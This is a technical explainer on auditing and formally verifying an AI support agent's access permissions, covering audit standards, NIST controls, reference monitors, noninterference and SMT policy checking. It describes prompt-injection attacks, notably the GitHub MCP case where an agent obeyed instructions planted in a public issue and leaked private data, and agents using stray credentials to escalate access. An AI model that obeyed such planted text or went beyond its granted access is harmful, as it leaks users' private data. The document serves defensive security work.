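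A Type 2 report is much better evidence, but it goes out of date. If it covers a period that ended in June and company B reads it in December, the operator may have changed the agent's permissions many times since. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who faces a significant gap like this should ask what has changed and seek more evidence as the risk rises.

Two audit reports can also both miss the same check. Suppose the operator rents the ticket system from another firm. The operator's SOC 2 report may exclude that firm's controls, while the firm's report may depend on customers setting their permissions correctly. The firm's auditor could then find that the ticket system enforces any policy a customer gives it, and the operator's auditor could find that a manager approves every policy, without either checking that the policy excludes company B's tickets. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor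 who relies on a supplier's report with such a condition has to evaluate whether the customer met it.

### Reasonable assurance

Even a Type 2 report with no exceptions offers only reasonable assurance, which auditing standards describe as high but not absolute. Under the PCAOB standard, effective controls provide reasonable assurance that financial reports are reliable, and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance about whether those controls have material weaknesses. A SOC 2 opinion also applies the term to both the controls and the audit.

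An auditor can make a claim about every input without being certain of it. The bigger limitation is that the controls don't have to prevent every error. Under the PCAOB definition, a material weakness exists only if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. Controls can therefore count as effective even if small errors get through, a large one remains a remote possibility, or staff catch errors only soon afterwards. These allowances make sense for accounts, which a company can correct, but they suit company B less well because nobody can undo the reading of a confidential ticket.

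The standard's reasons for caution are the limits of human diligence, lapses in judgment, collusion, and managers who override controls. The administrators who issue tokens and edit roles can have lapses of attention, unlike code that compares two fields. They can also override the whole arrangement, so the condition that the others stay true throughout the period needs evidence about people as well as software.

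An operator can still ask for an audit of the stronger claim by writing the control in absolute terms, as in the example above. Company B would then look for that control in the Type 2 report and judge whether the listed tests could support the word "only".

### Examine, interview and test

US government agencies and their contractors often assess controls with the procedures in NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022). Each procedure draws on three methods. Assessors examine documents, settings, records or the mechanism itself. They interview the people responsible. They test a mechanism by running it under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

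For each method, the assessor sets both depth and coverage to basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is how closely the assessor looks. A basic test treats the system as a black box, while a comprehensive one uses detailed knowledge of its internal structure. Coverage is which objects the assessor examines, and how many. Even comprehensive coverage requires only a sufficiently large sample, plus any objects of particular importance.

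AC-6 is the least-privilege control in the companion catalogue, SP 800-53. An assessor might apply it to the support agent as follows.

| Method | Basic depth | Comprehensive depth |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the access policy and the agent's list of permissions | Trace the permissions through the authorisation server's rules, a live token and the ticket system's settings, then compare them with the logs |
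| Interview | Ask who approved the scope and what the agent does | Ask how staff widen access in an emergency, who can issue tokens and which tools use accounts of their own |
| Test | Use the agent's token to request one of company B's tickets, a billing record and a deletion | Study the ownership check's code and choose difficult cases from it, such as merged or wrongly filed tickets |

The assessor should send the test requests directly instead of asking the model to make them. If the model declined to try, the test would give no information about the ticket system.

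An interview is weak evidence that a control works, because people describe what they believe the system does. But it may be the quickest way to learn that the drafting tool queries the billing table under its own account, which would not appear in any list of the agent's permissions.

An assessor could find that the operator satisfies AC-6 even if the claim about F is false, because AC-6 concerns only what the agent needs. If the ticket system's `read` scope covers every customer, the operator could argue that the agent needs that scope to do its job. The assessor might agree, even though Perm(c) would contain company B's tickets.

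The other conditions need other controls from the catalogue. AC-3 covers enforcing access decisions, IA-5 covers managing keys and passwords, and CM-3 covers controlling changes. AC-25 comes closest to a guarantee for every input, because it calls for an enforcement mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze completely. But none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes AC-25, so an assessor will rarely see it unless the operator has chosen it.

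### Testing an automated control once

Software normally makes the same decision when given the same request, data and settings, so auditors commonly test an automated control once for each kind of case instead of sampling many occasions. Benchmarking, described in paragraphs B28 to B33 of the PCAOB standard, extends this reasoning from one year to the next. The standard governs financial reporting and does not bind auditors of AI agents, but its reasoning applies to agents by analogy.

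Under that rule, an auditor may rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control without repeating it if the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the test and the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective. The auditor has to keep testing those general controls. This approach, called benchmarking, works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program that rarely changes and can get a reliable record of when the company last compiled that program.

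The ticket system's ownership check could meet these requirements. It is a defined piece of code, and an auditor can use the developers' change history to check whether the running version matches the one the auditor tested. Purchased software is an especially good candidate under the PCAOB rule if the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. A cloud service is a harder case because, although customers can't alter the code, the vendor can install a new version at any time, perhaps without announcing it.

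According to the same paragraphs, unchanged code may depend on data that does change. The standard's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. If someone corrupts the table, the program produces wrong interest even though its code is unchanged. The support agent's check similarly depends on the record of who owns each ticket and on the authorisation server's rules for what goes into the token.

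The auditor also has to renew the baseline from time to time, because the assumptions behind a control can stop being true. The PCAOB describes a control that works as long as a file contains only positive amounts and fails once negative ones appear. An ownership check written when each ticket belonged to a single company could fail in the same way after the help desk starts merging tickets from different companies.

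### When roles and tools change every week

Many operators revise an agent's permissions far more often than the code that checks them. The code may then qualify for benchmarking, but a test of last month's permissions is not evidence about this month's. Weekly revisions produce about 52 versions of the policy a year, and if the auditor examines only some of them, the claim again rests on a sample.

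The operator can reduce the problem by putting the important limits in a part of the system that seldom changes. With AWS keys, that part could be the permission boundary, which caps the agent's access even if someone revises the role's policy or the session policy. The auditor could test the boundary once and then check that nobody has changed or removed it. The auditor would also have to look for policies on individual resources that grant access outside the boundary, and for company B's files in company A's folder.

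Alternatively, the operator could run a program that inspects every proposed policy and rejects any that permits a request in F. That program is itself an automated control, and its code may stay the same for months while the policies change weekly. It helps only if it accounts for every request that a policy could permit. A program that tries 200 example requests against each new policy would still test only a sample, though faster.

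New tools are harder to deal with because a tool might come with its own account or let the agent bypass the ticket system's check. A benchmark of that check would not reveal either problem, so the operator needs evidence about each tool's credentials and connections before the agent can use it.

Replacing the model does not by itself invalidate the baseline, because the model is not part of the check. This is an advantage over a rule in the prompt, which an auditor would have to retest after each model change. But some evidence about the system may have depended on the old model. If the auditor concluded that no stray key was within reach because the old model never found one, the auditor can't rely on that conclusion for the new model.

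### What NIST and other bodies ask about agents

NIST has asked for evidence about agents but has not yet defined an audit test for them. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that NIST received about 650 responses, and concludes that the market still has to work out what evidence to require and when.

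In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to describe problems in current deployments. People share their credentials with agents, and long-lived keys sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. An assessor who checked only the agent's granted permissions would miss this risk. According to the post, organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens restricted to one audience, so an operator can't easily blame a broad token on missing standards.

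NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, calls for more than giving each agent its own identity. According to Biometric Update's summary, it also calls for deterministic access decisions, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. The first two are close to the reasoning behind the five conditions. Deterministic decisions justify testing each kind of case once, and the separation means the argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But the tenets are goals for builders, and an auditor would still need a way to check whether a system meets them.

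NIST plans a practice guide with example implementations. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still inviting comments on a rolling basis through the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.

Control overlays would be more directly useful to an assessor. An overlay specifies which controls in the general SP 800-53 catalogue apply to one type of system, and how. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of October 2026, the only overlay text on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January, so assessors of agents still have to interpret AC-6 for themselves.

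Private certification doesn't remove the need for that work. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not what an individual agent's token permits. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents launched in 2025, calls for outside experts to test agents' tool calls every three months. These tests can catch a permission that has expanded since the last round, but each round covers only a sample of the requests an agent might make.

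The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, gives the most detailed instructions to auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). Control IAM-18 restricts agents to the tools they need for the activity at hand, but its six audit steps mostly concern who may configure agents, how the company stores their credentials and whether anyone reviews the logs. None of the steps has auditors compare an agent's permissions with its task, although the general least-privilege control, IAM-05, has auditors check whether privileges match job responsibilities.

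AIS-11, on security boundaries for agents, comes closer to the claim about F. The auditor asks for a list of each agent's role, the interfaces it can call and its authorised actions, and verifies that technical barriers keep the agent within these limits. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't specify how to establish that an agent *cannot* exceed them. The control also includes a review of prompt hardening, which supports none of the five conditions.

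AIS-13, on isolating AI tools and plugins, contains the demand that goes furthest beyond a sample. The auditor first obtains a complete inventory of tools, outside integrations and agents with system access, then compares it with documents such as architecture diagrams, permission models and partnership agreements to check that nothing is missing. A complete inventory is valuable evidence for the support agent, because a forgotten tool may hold a second credential or offer a route around the check. But the Cloud Security Alliance then has the auditor select a representative sample by risk and inspect the isolation and access controls of those tools only. If the drafting tool looked harmless and was left out of the sample, the auditor could miss its access to the billing table.

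## Theory: what an access check can and cannot guarantee

The requirements that NIST's AC-25 sets for an enforcement mechanism go back to a study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson examined computers that people with different security clearances used at the same time, and assumed that one of these users was malicious and could write programs to attack the system. An operator today should similarly assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Operating systems of the period ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code could read any part of memory. A mistake almost anywhere in the code could expose everyone's data, and nobody could check all the code.

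### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed moving the decisions into one small component, called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program, and allows the attempt only if the program's user has permission for that kind of use. The component has to meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, every access invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test until people are sure it is correct.

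The requirement that every access invokes the monitor matches the condition that every request goes through the enforcement point. Protection from tampering supports the conditions that the check enforces the policy and that it keeps doing so throughout the period, because an agent that could edit a gateway's settings could switch the check off. The monitor must also be small enough to analyse completely, which lets someone find out whether the check is correct but doesn't make it correct. A gateway that asked a second language model to approve each request would fail this requirement, since nobody can analyse such a model completely.

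The monitor does not control the other conditions. Even a perfect monitor allows billing reads if the policy permits them, and accepts a second valid key if the agent finds one. Anderson therefore described the mechanism as a way to contain programs, not as a model of secure computing. Someone still has to decide what "secure" means for a particular system and its users.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among eight design principles. Under this principle, a system must check every access to every object, even during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Suppose the help desk restores a backup to a temporary server that lacks the ownership check. If the support agent's token works there, the agent can bypass the check until someone switches the server off. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems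 that remember an earlier decision instead of checking again, because the permission may have changed since. A service that accepts a revoked token until it expires takes this risk.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" argues for least privilege partly because it limits the damage from a mistake, and partly because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks how a privilege could have been misused. The paper also argues for fail-safe defaults, which means listing what a program may do rather than what it may not. If an operator forgets an entry in a list of allowed requests, the agent gets an error and someone complains, whereas a request missing from a list of forbidden ones succeeds and probably nobody notices. Operators should therefore use F, the set of forbidden requests, to check a policy rather than write a policy that permits everything outside F.

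### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies can be enforced by a monitor that watches a program's steps and intervenes before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

A monitor sees only the steps taken so far in a single run, so a policy it enforces must meet three requirements. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. A violation must be permanent, because the program might stop before later steps could correct it. A violation must also show after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never detect it. A policy that meets these requirements is a safety property, which means that for every run that violates it, there is some step i such that every possible continuation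 of the first i steps also violates it.

"No system carries out a delete request for the agent" is a safety property, and so is the whole claim about F, because if either is false, there is a first forbidden request that some system carried out. "Every ticket eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could still arrive however long the customer has waited. A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that every ticket gets a reply within an hour is broken at a definite moment, when the hour runs out, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

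Extra restrictions can't break a safety property, because they only remove some of a program's possible runs and leave the rest unchanged. An operator can therefore put a gateway in front of a service's own check to enforce both policies.

A monitor may also remember what has happened. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which needs only two states:

| State | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message |
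|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse |

Silverlock's design, in which permissions shrink as a task proceeds, is a more elaborate rule of this kind. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if it recognises every way to read a file and every way to send a message. An agent can send data by opening a web address, for example, because the address can contain the data.

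### When programs can change permissions

The claim about F also requires that the policy keep excluding F. If programs can change permissions, it can be impossible to determine in general whether it will. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. For example, one command might check that the caller owns a file and then give someone else the right to read it. Other commands create new users and files. A right leaks if a sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

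Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and starting table, whether a given right can leak. They built a table that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Each row represents one cell of the machine's tape. The rights in that row record the symbol written there and, if the machine is at that cell, its current state. Each command performs one step, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every system whether the right leaks.

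If commands can't create new users or objects, the question becomes decidable, but computing the answer would probably still take exponential time in the worst case. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors elsewhere in the paper, one in a proof about a restricted class of systems, but the main theorem still holds.

The theorem still allows a proof that one particular system is free of leaks. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which this can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

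A fixed scope avoids the difficulty. If nothing the agent does can change permissions, a program has to examine only one table to determine whether Perm(c) and F overlap. How easy that is depends on the policy language. Passing on ever narrower credentials is also harmless. The difficulty returns if the agent can create accounts, assign roles or issue tokens. It can also return if the agent can edit ordinary data that an access check reads. For example, if the ticket system's ownership check reads a ticket's company field and the agent can edit that field, each edit can work like a grant of access, so F should include those edits too.

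Administrators can also change the table. An owner who may give access away can always cause a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted people from the table before asking whether a right can leak.

### Why secrecy requires comparing runs

"No billing data influenced this reply" is not a safety property, although it looks like another rule for a monitor. Suppose an agent that can read billing records ends each draft with either "Regards" or "Best wishes", and the customer's account is either paid or overdue. If the agent chooses the ending at random, all four combinations of ending and account status occur, and the customer learns nothing about the account from the ending.

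Now suppose the agent writes "Regards" only when the account is paid and "Best wishes" only when it is overdue. A customer who knows the pattern can tell the account's status from the ending. The harmless agent could have produced either run. No monitor can identify the leak from one draft, because the leak lies in how the drafts differ. Restricting an agent's behaviour can therefore create a leak, since this agent does only things the harmless one might have done.

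Schneider concludes that monitors of this kind can't enforce exactly the absence of information flow. They can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, but that rule also blocks some harmless runs. For example, withholding all billing data from the agent prevents the leak through the endings, but the agent then can't give a useful reply about an invoice.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the comparison between runs a precise form, which they called noninterference. Let w be the sequence of commands that all users of a system enter, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands of one group, G. Let out(w) be what another user, u, sees after w. Then G does not interfere with u if

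for every sequence w, out(w) = out(p(w)).

The equation means that u would see the same thing if the members of G had done nothing. Suppose a billing clerk marks an account as overdue, the support agent drafts a reply, and the customer reads it. We can test for interference by deleting the clerk's command and running the rest again. If the reply's ending changes from "Best wishes" to "Regards", the clerk's action has interfered with what the customer sees. One pair of runs that differ is enough to reveal a leak, but there could still be a leak however many pairs match, because the equation must hold for every w.

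The systems that Goguen and Meseguer describe are deterministic. A language model's output may be partly random, so applying their test to one would require fixing the random choices or comparing the probabilities of different replies. The test must also cover everything u can observe, not only the words of a reply. For example, researchers have measured a leak through the number of permitted calls an agent made.

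### Authority used for the wrong purpose

An agent can also do harm with authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term in its title. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept its compiler in a directory that also held the customers' billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory because it recorded statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

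The compiler had authority from two sources, the company for the statistics and the user for the debugging output. When it asked to open a file, it couldn't specify which authority to use. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

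A December 2025 post from the UK's NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record's report on the post, the traditional fixes don't carry over to language models. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, instead recommends capabilities for agents.

Both positions are partly right. Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's code used one reference for statistics and another for debugging output, and no user could change that. An attacker's text can influence which capability a language model chooses, but capabilities still work if ordinary code makes the choice before the model reads any untrusted text.

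### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a case in which every request was permitted and private data still leaked. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In the demonstration, a user with both kinds had connected an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to their account through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent.

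The user asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read them, followed the instructions in them and fetched information from the user's private repositories. It then put this information in a pull request (a proposed change to the project) in the public repository, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

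The attack exploited no bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account. The account's owner may read issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, so each request was legitimate in isolation. If F had contained only deletions, all five conditions could have been true, and the claim about F would have held throughout the attack. But the token would have violated the condition that Perm(c) and F do not overlap, even before the attack, if F had contained reads of private repositories.

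Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it used the owner's authority on behalf of an attacker who had permission only to write on the public repository.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. Like Schneider's rule against sending after reading, it is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. An agent that had started with the public repository's issues could not then have read a private one. But the rule applies only to the tools on its list, and also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories.

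GitHub's own measures address other parts of the attack. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server scanned tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys, and blocked them unless the user chose to proceed. A salary or a plan to move abroad would presumably pass such a scan. A December post by GitHub (2025) introduced filters that remove hidden text but not visible instructions, and an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which hides issues and comments from the model if they were written by people without permission to change the code. Lockdown mode would have kept a stranger's issue away from the model, but it also prevents the agent from answering strangers' bug reports.

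Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies to a later bug in lockdown mode. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a server with several users that looked up repository access with the first user's token, stored the results and reused them for everyone else. The server could therefore misjudge whether text was safe to show to another user's agent.

### What scopes leave out

Critics of scopes argue that a list of permissions can't express intent. The GitHub user wanted to know about some open issues, but the token recorded only what the account could do. Invariant Labs, which sells monitoring software for agents, adds that token permissions are often too rigid for useful work and prefers rules that depend on what the agent has already done.

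The obvious explanation for the demonstrated attack is that the token was too broad. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub issues tokens limited to a single repository. The task involved only the public repository, so with a token limited to it, the model could have followed every instruction in the issue and still found nothing private to publish. Even when a narrow token doesn't prevent harm, it limits how much an attacker can take.

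A scoped credential offers weaker protection when a task needs both private data and untrusted text. Company A's support agent can read every customer's tickets to see how staff solved similar problems. An instruction hidden in ticket 4127 could make the agent copy another customer's home address into its draft. The agent would use only permitted requests, none of which is in F, so only the staff member who checks the draft could stop the address from reaching the attacker. A token limited to ticket 4127 would prevent this, but the agent could no longer consult earlier tickets.

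Splitting the work between two agents would close part of the gap. The first could read only the new ticket and choose a product and a type of fault from fixed lists. The second, given only those choices, could search earlier tickets and draft the reply. An attacker might still influence which product the first agent chose, but couldn't pass instructions to the second. The reply would be worse whenever the customer's problem didn't fit the lists.

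Another approach, information-flow control, labels private data and stops anything with that label from reaching a public place. A model mixes everything in its input, so the cautious assumption is that anything it writes after reading private data contains some of it. Under that assumption, the control amounts to Schneider's rule against sending after reading, and it blocks many harmless replies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

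No proof can settle what belongs in F. Goguen and Meseguer divide the work on a secure system into four steps, which are finding out what its users need, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They write that only the last step is purely mathematical. Company B might be satisfied with an F that protects its own tickets, but a customer of company A would also want to forbid the agent from reading one customer's address while it answers another customer. The operator could prove that company B's tickets are protected without having considered customers' addresses. An auditor should therefore ask who chose F, and then try to build a harmful sequence out of permitted requests. That search should start from what private data the agent can read, who can write text that reaches it, and where those people can see what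 it produces.

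## Proof: checking a permission policy against every possible request

Once someone has chosen the forbidden set F, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can often determine whether Perm(c) overlaps it. The solver works on a logical formula that describes the requests, because a rule with a wildcard covers infinitely many names and they can't all be tried one at a time. It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The "theories" are rules for reasoning about particular kinds of data, such as text and whole numbers.

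### From a policy to a formula

Suppose the ticket system identifies each ticket by a path, such as `tickets/A/4127`, and the operator writes this rule for the support agent:

> Allow `read` on `tickets/A*`.

The asterisk matches any run of characters, including none. If a is the operation and r is the path, the rule becomes a formula that is true of the requests it permits and false of all others:

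P(a, r): a = "read", and r begins with "tickets/A".

Every path consists of "tickets/", a company name k in capital letters, a slash and a ticket number n. The agent must not read any other company's tickets, so this part of the forbidden set is

F(a, r): a = "read", and r = "tickets/" + k + "/" + n, where k ≠ "A".

The solver looks for a request that makes both formulas true. If it finds one, it reports "satisfiable" and can return the request, which is called a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no request is both permitted and forbidden. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the question looks like this, leaving out the operation because it is `read` in both formulas:

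```text
(declare-const k String)                  ; company
(declare-const n String)                  ; ticket number
(define-fun r () String (str.++ "tickets/" k "/" n))
(assert (str.in_re k (re.+ (re.range "A" "Z"))))
(assert (str.in_re n (re.+ (re.range "0" "9"))))
(assert (str.prefixof "tickets/A" r))     ; the policy permits it
(assert (not (= k "A")))                  ; the operator forbids it
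(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

A solver could return k = "AB" and n = "7", which gives the path `tickets/AB/7`. That ticket belongs to company AB, but the rule permits the agent to read it because the path begins with `tickets/A`.

The operator corrects the rule to `tickets/A/*`, so r must now begin with "tickets/A/". A company name contains only letters, so the first slash after "tickets/" comes directly after k. This means k must be "A", which contradicts k ≠ "A", so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This reasoning works for names and numbers of any length, but it depends on names containing only letters. If the help desk accepted a customer called "A/B", the corrected rule would expose that customer's tickets too.

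Ordinary tests could easily have missed the original fault:

| Request | Under `tickets/A*` | Under `tickets/A/*` |
|---|---|---|
| Read `tickets/A/4127` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read `tickets/B/12` | Refused | Refused |
| Read `tickets/AB/7` | Allowed | Refused |

A tester who tried only companies A and B would see the right result from both rules. Testing every current customer would also reveal no error if no other customer's name began with A. But if company AB signed up later, the agent could read its tickets even though nobody had changed the policy.

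### Zelkova and the AWS policy language

Real policies have more parts than this rule. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies into formulas. Each statement in such a policy either allows or denies access. It names the principals (whoever makes the request), the actions and the resources, and it can add conditions, such as a range of internet addresses. A policy permits a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does:

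P = (Allow₁ or Allow₂ or …) and not (Deny₁ or Deny₂ or …).

The translation has to get small details right. For example, the pattern `ab*bc` doesn't match "abc", although "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc". Zelkova normally translates a wildcard into requirements on the beginning, middle and end of the text, so it needs an extra constraint to rule out matches where the beginning and end overlap.

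Conditions can also mislead a human reader. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both seem to allow messages from only one source. The second uses the `ForAllValues` operator, which also counts the condition as met when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to that queue. Zelkova correctly reports that only the second policy allows public access.

With wildcards, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Real policies are usually much easier than the worst case. In a random sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If the solvers run out of time, or the policy contains something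 Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown".

An auditor should treat an "unknown" result as no evidence. AWS's storage service likewise treats a storage area as public if the check on it times out.

In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) puts the figure at a billion.

### Checking each new version

Zelkova's basic operation compares two policies. Policy N grants nothing beyond policy R if the formula "N permits the request and R does not" is unsatisfiable. Users can therefore write the limit they want as another policy, without learning a solver's language.

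AWS built IAM Access Analyzer, a service for its customers, on top of Zelkova. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced checks that a team can run on a policy before deploying it. The "access not granted" check takes a list of actions and resources and passes if the policy permits none of them. The "no new access" check passes if the policy permits nothing beyond a reference policy. A third check looks for public access to a resource.

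AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives examples of changes that a busy reviewer might approve. In one, the existing policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own names. The new version lists the same two actions but omits the tag condition, so the "no new access" check fails. In another, a developer adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*` to a policy. The check fails because the wildcard covers `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which is on the list of sensitive actions, although a text search of the policy for "DeleteTable" would have found nothing.

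"No new access" suits the support agent better, because F covers every company except A, including companies that aren't customers yet. The operator's reference could be the session policy for ticket attachments, which allows only files under `company-a/`. A later policy that allowed `company-a*` would fail the check, because it would also allow files under `company-ab/`.

A fixed reference also makes it practical to change permissions every week. If R shares no request with F, and the check shows that a new version permits nothing outside R, then the new version shares no request with F either. The operator has to prove only once that R and F share no request, then run one comparison covering every request for each revision.

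The check protects the live system only if a failure stops the change. In AWS's example, the software runs both checks whenever a developer proposes a change and posts any failure as a comment, which the team can consider before merging. An auditor should ask whether staff can merge a change that fails, and who can edit the live policy outside this process.

### When several policies apply to one request

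AWS may consult policies on the role, the resource and the wider organisation before it allows a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking each policy separately can give the wrong answer. In its example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a file in account 222's storage bucket, Photo.

| Policy on Ace | Policy on the bucket | Result |
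|---|---|---|
| None | Allows account 111 | Refused |
| Allows reading from Photo | None | Refused |
| Allows reading from Photo | Allows account 111 | Allowed |

The bucket's policy doesn't name Ace, but AWS lets the administrator of account 111 pass the account's permission on to Ace. Someone who checked only the bucket's policy would conclude that Ace has no access and expect AWS to refuse the last request too. An operator who combined the results of separate checks could therefore present a proof that Ace has no access when it does.

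Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how the AWS engine combines policies and uses Zelkova to analyze each individual policy. They compared the model with the real engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. The same tests revealed two cases that AWS's documentation didn't fully describe, so a proof that relied on it could have reached a false conclusion. AWS has since changed the documentation.

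The solver covers every request within the model, but the evidence that the model matches the engine comes from tests. Those tests varied whether each policy allowed or denied a request, but not how the policy was written. They are still good evidence, because the researchers chose them to cover every way the engine combines decisions.

One of Amazon's own security tools uses the model to find everyone whose policies allow access to especially sensitive data, such as payment and health records. When the paper appeared, the service was internal to Amazon, and AWS was working on versions for customers.

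### Stedi's check on its own staff

Stedi, which sells software components for storing and processing data, used a solver to try to prove that no employee could ever access a customer's data (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*). This promise is much like the support agent's.

Stedi's employees use AWS roles, and someone with one role can sometimes take on another in a different account. A complete search would have to follow every chain of roles. To avoid this, Stedi copied its organisation-wide policies into each customer's account and examined only the roles there.

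For each role, the program ran two checks against a set D of permissions on data. It labelled the role "allowed" if the role permitted everything in D, "prohibited" if it permitted nothing in D, and "inconclusive" if it permitted only part of it.

In the run that Jeon and colleagues report, D covered reading and writing any stored file. They expected three roles that didn't belong to the customer to be "allowed" and the rest to be "prohibited". The program found those three, plus an "inconclusive" role that could read every file but write none.

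"Inconclusive" is a misleading label for that role. If the promise is that staff can't read customer data, a staff role that can read every file breaks it. The check returned "inconclusive" only because D combined reading with writing, and it would have returned "allowed" for reading alone. Only a result of "prohibited" supports the claim that every request in a set is forbidden.

The run found a role Stedi hadn't expected, but it didn't prove that employees could never access the data. An auditor would also have to ask who could use the three expected roles.

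The program also left out policies attached to resources, so it could miss a storage bucket shared directly with an outside account. It left out conditions too. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement is fairly safe, because the policy then looks broader than it is, but ignoring one on a deny statement makes the denial look broader than it is, which can hide real access.

### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

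Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS for applications that make their own access decisions. It also applies directly to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies. The support agent's rule might look like this:

```text
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent-a",
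  action == Action::"readTicket",
  resource is Ticket
) when { resource.company == Company::"A" };
```

The rule compares the ticket's company with company A itself, so it avoids the fault with `tickets/A*`. The operator can write the forbidden reads as a second policy by copying the first and changing `==` to `!=` in the last line. Torlak describes a way to check whether two sets of policies are disjoint, meaning that no request satisfies both. For these two policies, being disjoint means that Perm(c) and F do not overlap.

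*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language designed so that its translation into logic has three properties. The translation is sound, so if the analysis finds no violation, there is none. It is complete, so every violation the analysis reports could really occur. It is also decidable, so some procedure always reaches an answer eventually, although a particular solver might run out of time. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

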